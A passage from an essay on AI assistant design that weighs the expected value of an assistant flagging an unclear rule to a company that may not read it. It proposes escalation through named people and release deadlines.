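### A flag nobody reads

The scheme fails if the head of product has left the company and nobody reads the flag. The assistant then keeps applying its provisional reading indefinitely. The company might even be worse off than if the assistant had sent no flag, because anyone who checks the records may assume that someone is dealing with the problem.

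Suppose the author's answer would improve each later session by v, n such sessions are still to come, and somebody reads and answers the flag with probability q. If reading it costs c, the flag is worth

qnv − c.

If the assistant offers an hour in the meantime, the author's answer might add 2 points per session, or 800 points over 400 sessions. With a one-in-ten chance of an answer, the flag's expected value is only 80 points, before subtracting the effort of reading it. If there is no chance of an answer, the flag is worth nothing. Each unnecessary flag also makes the others less likely to be answered, if authors, like clinicians, respond less as alerts accumulate.

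A system should therefore choose its provisional reading as if it might become permanent, unless it has evidence that someone responds to its flags. Letting every informed adult continue until 6 a.m. is tolerable for one night but may be a poor policy for a student who does it three times a week.

The flag can also include a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The consequence should fall on the company and not on its students, so switching off night sessions would be the wrong choice. It would be better to send the flag to a second named person after two weeks, and to block the app's next release if nobody has answered after four. Someone might then pick an interpretation without much thought just to get the release out, but a named person would still have made the choice, and anyone who disagreed would know whom to ask.
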